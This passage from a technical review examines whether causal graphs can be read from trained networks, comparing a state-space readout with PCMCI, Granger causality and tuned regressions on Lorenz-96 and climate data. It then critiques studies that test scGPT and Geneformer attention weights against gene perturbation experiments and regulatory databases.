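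A linear model of the same capacity did as well as or better than Mamba on all six simulated datasets. On a chaotic system with three variables, the linear model's AUROC was 0.94 and Mamba's was 0.52. This makes sense because a linear model's prediction is W_out W_in multiplied by the input, so the readout gives the size of ordinary regression coefficients, which are also the model's gradients. In Mamba, the same product leaves out most of the calculation.

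In 48 comparisons with carefully tuned linear regressions, the readout gave a better graph than the best regression only six times and never gave a better forecast. The regressions included Lasso, which has a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero. Since the method wasn't an excellent forecaster, it wasn't a good test of what happens when an excellent forecaster learns a graph.

**Known graphs.** They then compared methods on Lorenz-96, a simulated chaotic system whose equations give an unambiguous graph, and on monthly climate records. The table gives the AUROC for the six methods in the climate comparison. (The "lagged bottleneck" is a version of their method that receives several past time steps.)

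| Method | Lorenz-96 | Climate, first list of edges | Climate, corrected list |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCMCI | 0.986 | 0.771 | 0.704 |
| Granger causality, in pairs | 0.979 | 0.819 | 0.605 |
| Tuned Lasso | 0.974 | 0.799 | 0.630 |
| Tuned ridge regression | 0.974 | 0.729 | 0.617 |
| Lagged bottleneck | 0.916 | 0.813 | 0.617 |
| State-space readout | 0.722 | 0.792 | 0.864 |

On Lorenz-96, the state-space readout was clearly the worst of the six, although it looks like the best if you read only the last column.

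The climate ranking changed because of a mistake in the list of true edges. It included edges in both directions between two measures of El Niño, one based on sea temperature and the other on air pressure. Lade and colleagues point out that these are the same physical signal with opposite signs, so neither measure causes the other. They removed the two edges, and Granger causality fell from first to last while the state-space readout rose to first. (They describe this as removing two of six edges, although only three remain in the corrected list.)

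The last column shows very little about which method is better, because only three of the 30 possible edges between the six variables are on the corrected list. Moving one of those three from the top of a method's ranking to the bottom would lower its AUROC by 0.33, which is more than the largest difference in the column, 0.26.

**Sample size and type of intervention.** The recordings with interventions supplemented the original ones, so the models trained on them also had more data. Lade and colleagues added a comparison with the same amount of purely observational data and concluded that sample size explained roughly 60 per cent of the apparent benefit of interventions. That benefit had p-values below 10⁻⁵ in all twelve settings with 20 random seeds, but more seeds could not have revealed the problem because every seed had the same flaw.

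The interventions had also replaced a variable with a new random number at every step. When the researchers held the variable at a constant value instead, the advantage over Lasso was significant in only three of twelve settings and averaged 0.002.

The final comparison applied older methods to the same data. With 30 variables, random interventions raised the AUROC of pairwise Granger causality by 0.095, more than the readout gained at any size tested (0.026 to 0.054). The benefit therefore didn't come from anything specific to the neural network.

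These controls are convincing about the readout but less so about interventions. Lade and colleagues call the random replacement non-standard, but setting a variable at random makes an experiment informative, as with the random actions of Seitzer and colleagues. The random values probably did harm because the models still had to predict the replaced variable, which no longer depended on its parents. A better analysis would use that variable only as a possible cause during the intervention. The null result with constant values is weak evidence that interventions don't help to find a graph, because a variable held constant provides no variation from which to learn its effects.

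The readout still had a few modest advantages. With 20 variables, 300 time steps and mild nonlinearity, it beat the best regression by 0.121 on average, but both failed when the nonlinearity was stronger. Lade and colleagues don't recommend the readout as a method for finding causes.

### What the successes have in common

The positive and negative results are compatible, because the successful methods worked on data that already determined the graph. The following conditions appear to matter most:

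- **The record includes the common causes.** Nichani and colleagues put every parent in the sequence, and Wang and colleagues and Muhammad and colleagues assume that no hidden process creates a misleading link.
- **Time or position fixes the direction.** In all of these studies, causes come before their effects, so the network only has to find out which earlier variables matter.
- **Each cause adds information that the loss rewards.** A cause that cancels out, duplicates another variable or affects only the variance can disappear from a forecaster trained on squared error.
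- **The same graph applies to enough data.** The graph was either fixed or shared by several examples, and accuracy fell sharply when it changed often.
- **The readout follows the route that the information takes.** Attention worked when the tokens had not yet mixed, or when researchers knew exactly what each layer did. In deeper networks, gradients worked better.

The first three conditions concern the data and the loss, so a larger network doesn't satisfy them. When they hold, a neural network may not be necessary, as the results of PCMCI and Granger causality on Lorenz-96 show. A transformer is most justified when the relationships are nonlinear and there is plenty of data.

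World models trained on video are likely to have particular trouble with the fourth condition. A network can learn one rule for collisions from many different collisions, but these methods average over recordings and would merge the separate local graphs into one. These methods also use known variables, such as temperatures or coins, as tokens, whereas a world model has to learn its slots from pixels. If one slot contains parts of two balls, no readout can recover the arrow between them.

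## Attention in cell models tested against gene perturbations

Researchers can compare attention edges with the results of real interventions more easily in cell models than in video models. Each token can stand for a named gene, so the model doesn't have to learn its objects from pixels, and experimenters can change the activity of one gene at a time.

A gene is active, or expressed, when the cell copies it into RNA. Some genes produce transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and raise or lower the activity of other genes. A gene regulatory network is a causal graph with an arrow from each transcription factor to the genes it regulates.

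### What scGPT and Geneformer predict

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in individual cells. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained scGPT, a transformer, on such counts from 33 million human cells. Each token combines a gene's identity with its activity level, and the model learns to predict the levels of some genes from the others.

Geneformer's input is a list of a cell's genes in order of activity, without the activity levels. Each gene is ranked by its activity relative to its own typical level, so genes that are very active in every cell don't fill the top places. During training, some of the genes are hidden, and the model has to identify each one from a vocabulary of 20,271. *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* (Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes versions trained on about 104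 million cells.

During this training, neither network is a world model in the usual sense, because the data are snapshots with no actions or later states. scGPT comes closer when it is trained further to predict a cell's gene activity after a particular gene is perturbed. The snapshots also don't show which of two genes changes first, so researchers can't use timing to determine the direction of an edge between genes that rise and fall together.

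### Why people read the attention as a gene network

A neural network needs information from related genes to fill in a hidden one, and attention assigns a weight to every pair of genes. Cui and colleagues therefore say that scGPT's attention maps implicitly encode regulatory relationships. The survey *Foundation models in omics research* also presents attention weights as a way to infer regulatory networks.

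Cui and colleagues checked this with two transcription factors. They compared scGPT's attention in normal cells with its attention in cells where experimenters had suppressed DDIT3, and picked the 20 genes that seemed most influenced. All 20 were listed as DDIT3 targets in a database of where proteins bind to DNA. For the other factor, BHLHE40, 19 of the 20 genes were listed as targets.

These numbers are hard to judge without knowing how many of the candidate genes the database lists as targets. If it listed 90 per cent of them, 20 genes chosen at random would include about 18 targets. The model's input also included gene activity measured after the suppression, so a simple comparison of the two groups of cells might have found the same genes.

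Geneformer's developers have stronger evidence, but it doesn't come from attention weights. In an interview in *Current opinions on large cellular models*, a Geneformer developer describes simulating changes to genes in the model's input. The simulations pointed to a transcription factor in heart muscle cells, and a laboratory experiment then confirmed that the cells need it to contract properly. The evidence of causal influence comes from the experiment, because the simulations tested only how the model's output depends on its input.

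### Predicting which genes respond

Experimenters can suppress a chosen gene with CRISPR interference or make it more active with CRISPR activation. They then sequence the cells to see which other genes' activity changed. Because the experimenters set the chosen gene's activity themselves, a common cause can't explain these changes.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, preprint, February 2026) tests attention edges against gene perturbation experiments. The study includes 37 analyses with 153 statistical tests, covering four cell types and two kinds of perturbation. Its main results come from K562, a leukaemia cell line, and RPE1, a retinal cell line, because the other two cell types, T cells and neurons, had only seven usable perturbations each.

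The main test used Geneformer and went as follows:

1. Run the model on unperturbed cells and average the attention weights over the cells and over the heads of one layer. (Kendiukhov had chosen layer 13 in advance, using brain data.)
2. For each suppressed gene, rank all the other genes by their attention edge with it.
3. Calculate how well this ranking separates the genes that responded from those that didn't.

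Kendiukhov compared attention with the correlation between the two genes' activity and with three measures that describe only the possible target: its average activity, its variance, and how often sequencing fails to detect it. The table gives AUROCs. (For RPE1, the attention weights come from layer 15.)

| Ranking | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
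| Variance of the target | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| All three target measures combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

Attention scored well above chance, but even the worst of the three target measures scored 0.81 in K562. A gene's variance is the same whichever gene the experimenters suppress, so it can't contain any information about which genes regulate which. It predicts well because some genes respond to almost anything, or because their changes are easier to detect. A score of 0.70 therefore doesn't show that a ranking contains information about pairs of genes.

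To test whether attention contains information that the target measures lack, Kendiukhov combined them in a joint prediction. Adding attention made no difference to the prediction in either cell type. The result also held with a nonlinear model and when the test used target genes that were absent from training.

In RPE1 cells, attention did much better than correlation, but apparently only because it was a better proxy for the target measures. After Kendiukhov removed their contribution, attention's AUROC for recovering known regulatory pairs fell from 0.722 to 0.527. Both comparisons matter because a study that compared attention only with correlation could have concluded that Geneformer had learned about regulation.

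A more direct test would be to fix the target gene and predict which of the 280 perturbations in K562 changed it. The target's variance would then be the same for every perturbation and would score exactly 0.5 as a predictor, so any higher score would have to come from the perturbed gene or the pair.

The results for the second kind of perturbation need checking. Kendiukhov reports that attention did worse than correlation (0.55 against 0.65) in Adamson and colleagues' CRISPR activation experiment on K562 cells, but Cui and colleagues describe the data as CRISPR interference. If they are right, this part of the study doesn't test a second kind of perturbation.

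### Responding genes and direct targets

A gene can respond to a perturbation without being a direct target, because the effect may reach it through other genes. A direct target may also fail to respond if the cell compensates for the perturbation.

The test is therefore not very sensitive to direct regulation. In K562, about 56 of the 1,999 candidate genes responded to a typical perturbation. If three of them were direct targets and attention identified those three perfectly, moving them to the top of the ranking would raise the AUROC from 0.895 to only about 0.901. A noisier signal would raise it by less.

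The July 2026 journal version, *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, makes this distinction much more clearly and adds a control. Kendiukhov simulated 300 genes with known regulation, and adding edge scores raised the AUROC by between 0.45 and 0.52. This shows that the method can detect regulation. But because the simulation rescaled the genes so that variance was useless, it doesn't show that the method would detect a weak signal on top of a very good baseline.

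Kendiukhov also compared attention with databases of known biology. In Geneformer's earliest layer, attention matched known interactions between proteins, with an AUROC of 0.64. In layer 15, it matched TRRUST, a database of transcription factors and their targets, with an AUROC of 0.75. In a separate check on nine transcription factors, attention in layer 13 ranked known targets above other genes for all nine, with an average AUROC of 0.65.

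Attention contains some information about regulation, but not enough to treat a particular edge as causal, because true edges are very rare. In one of Kendiukhov's datasets, the TRRUST database listed 61 of 75,962 candidate pairs. A threshold that caught half of the listed pairs and only a tenth of the others would return about 30 listed pairs and 7,600 unlisted ones. Some of the unlisted pairs may be real edges, since the database is incomplete, but nobody could tell which from the attention map.

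A ranking can also match a database without identifying the right pairs. Some transcription factors have many known targets, so giving those factors high scores with every gene improves the match. For correlation edges, a random network that kept only each factor's number of targets had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.76 for the real scores. *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models carries incremental gene-regulatory signal across tissues* adds that genes may rise and fall together because they share a regulator or because the sample mixes several cell types.

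The preprint's results suggest that the properties of single genes are a bigger problem than co-expression, meaning correlated activity between genes. Controlling for the correlation between two genes left 97 per cent of the match with TRRUST. Controlling for the properties of single genes in K562 removed about 76 per cent of layer 13's above-chance score. The claim that attention captures co-expression is in the preprint's title but not in the journal version's.

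### Removing the heads that match known regulation

Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well they matched TRRUST. Removing the top 50 did not significantly lower the AUROC for responding genes (0.704 to 0.701), but removing 20 random heads did (to 0.697). Kendiukhov concludes that the heads that look regulatory have no special causal importance and that the useful information is spread across the network.

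This conclusion seems too strong, even apart from the usual problems with ablation. The AUROC here measures attention edges, not the accuracy of Geneformer's predictions, so the experiment doesn't show whether those predictions depend on the removed heads. The starting AUROC of 0.704 is also exactly layer 13's score in the main test. If Kendiukhov measured layer 13 again, removing anything after that layer's attention step could not have changed the result.

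That would explain why removing every head in layer 14, or the feed-forward networks in layers 13 to 15, left the score unchanged at 0.704. Attention matches TRRUST best in late layers, so many of the top heads probably come too late to affect the score, while a random set includes more early heads.

The journal version repeats the experiment on scGPT, this time measuring how well the remaining attention matches TRRUST. Removing heads did do harm there:

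| Tissue | Drop without the 20 best-matching heads | Average drop without 20 random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Immune | 0.039 | 0.063 |
| Kidney | 0.046 | 0.077 |
| Brain | 0.101 | 0.067 |

The best-matching heads were not consistently more important than random ones. However, results for the random sets varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.041 to 0.054, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

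### Grouping cells by state

Kendiukhov also proposes Cell-State Stratified Interpretability (CSSI), a way to recover better networks. If gene A regulates gene B in only one of six cell types, averaging the edge score over all the cells dilutes it. CSSI instead groups similar cells, calculates the scores within each group, and usually keeps the highest score for each pair of genes.

According to the abstract, CSSI improves the recovery of known networks up to 1.85-fold. The main text attributes this figure to brain data, but in the preprint's supplement it comes from simulated cells with six known states, where the F1 score rose from 0.486 to 0.900. In a test based on real blood cell types, CSSI found all 22 known edges, compared with 19 without grouping, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

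The gains were also small with Geneformer's real attention weights. The largest was 0.06 in AUROC, in a layer that started near chance, and the best layer, layer 13, didn't improve. Grouping cells makes sense when a sample mixes cell types, but 1.85 is not a realistic estimate of how much it improves attention maps. Grouping also doesn't help predict which genes respond to a perturbation.

### Other evaluations

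The study has a single author, Kendiukhov, and covers only two models, and most of its perturbation results come from Geneformer. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) also casts doubt on such models, citing three benchmarks from other groups as evidence that they don't consistently beat simpler methods at predicting the effects of perturbations, though Cui and colleagues had reported that scGPT did better than two specialised models, GEARS and CPA. Both findings concern the models' full predictions, so they don't test attention edges.

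Kalfon, Samaran and colleagues (2025), in *scPRINT*, are more optimistic about attention. They trained their own cell model to infer gene networks and report that it outperformed scGPT, Geneformer and older methods on most of their benchmarks. In one version, they used half of a database of known connections to choose which attention heads to average and kept the other half for testing. This is a reasonable way to choose among many heads, but it requires a partly known graph. They were also evaluating their own model, and agreement with a database has the limits described above.

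Geneformer's attention might match regulation better in healthy tissue than in the cells used for the two main tests. Chen and colleagues left cancer cells and immortalised cell lines out of the training data because mutations may change what their genes do. The main tests used K562, which is a cancer line, and RPE1, which is an immortalised one, so the model had not learned from either kind of cell. The T cells in Kendiukhov's study came directly from human donors and would have been a fairer test, but seven perturbations are too few to settle the question.
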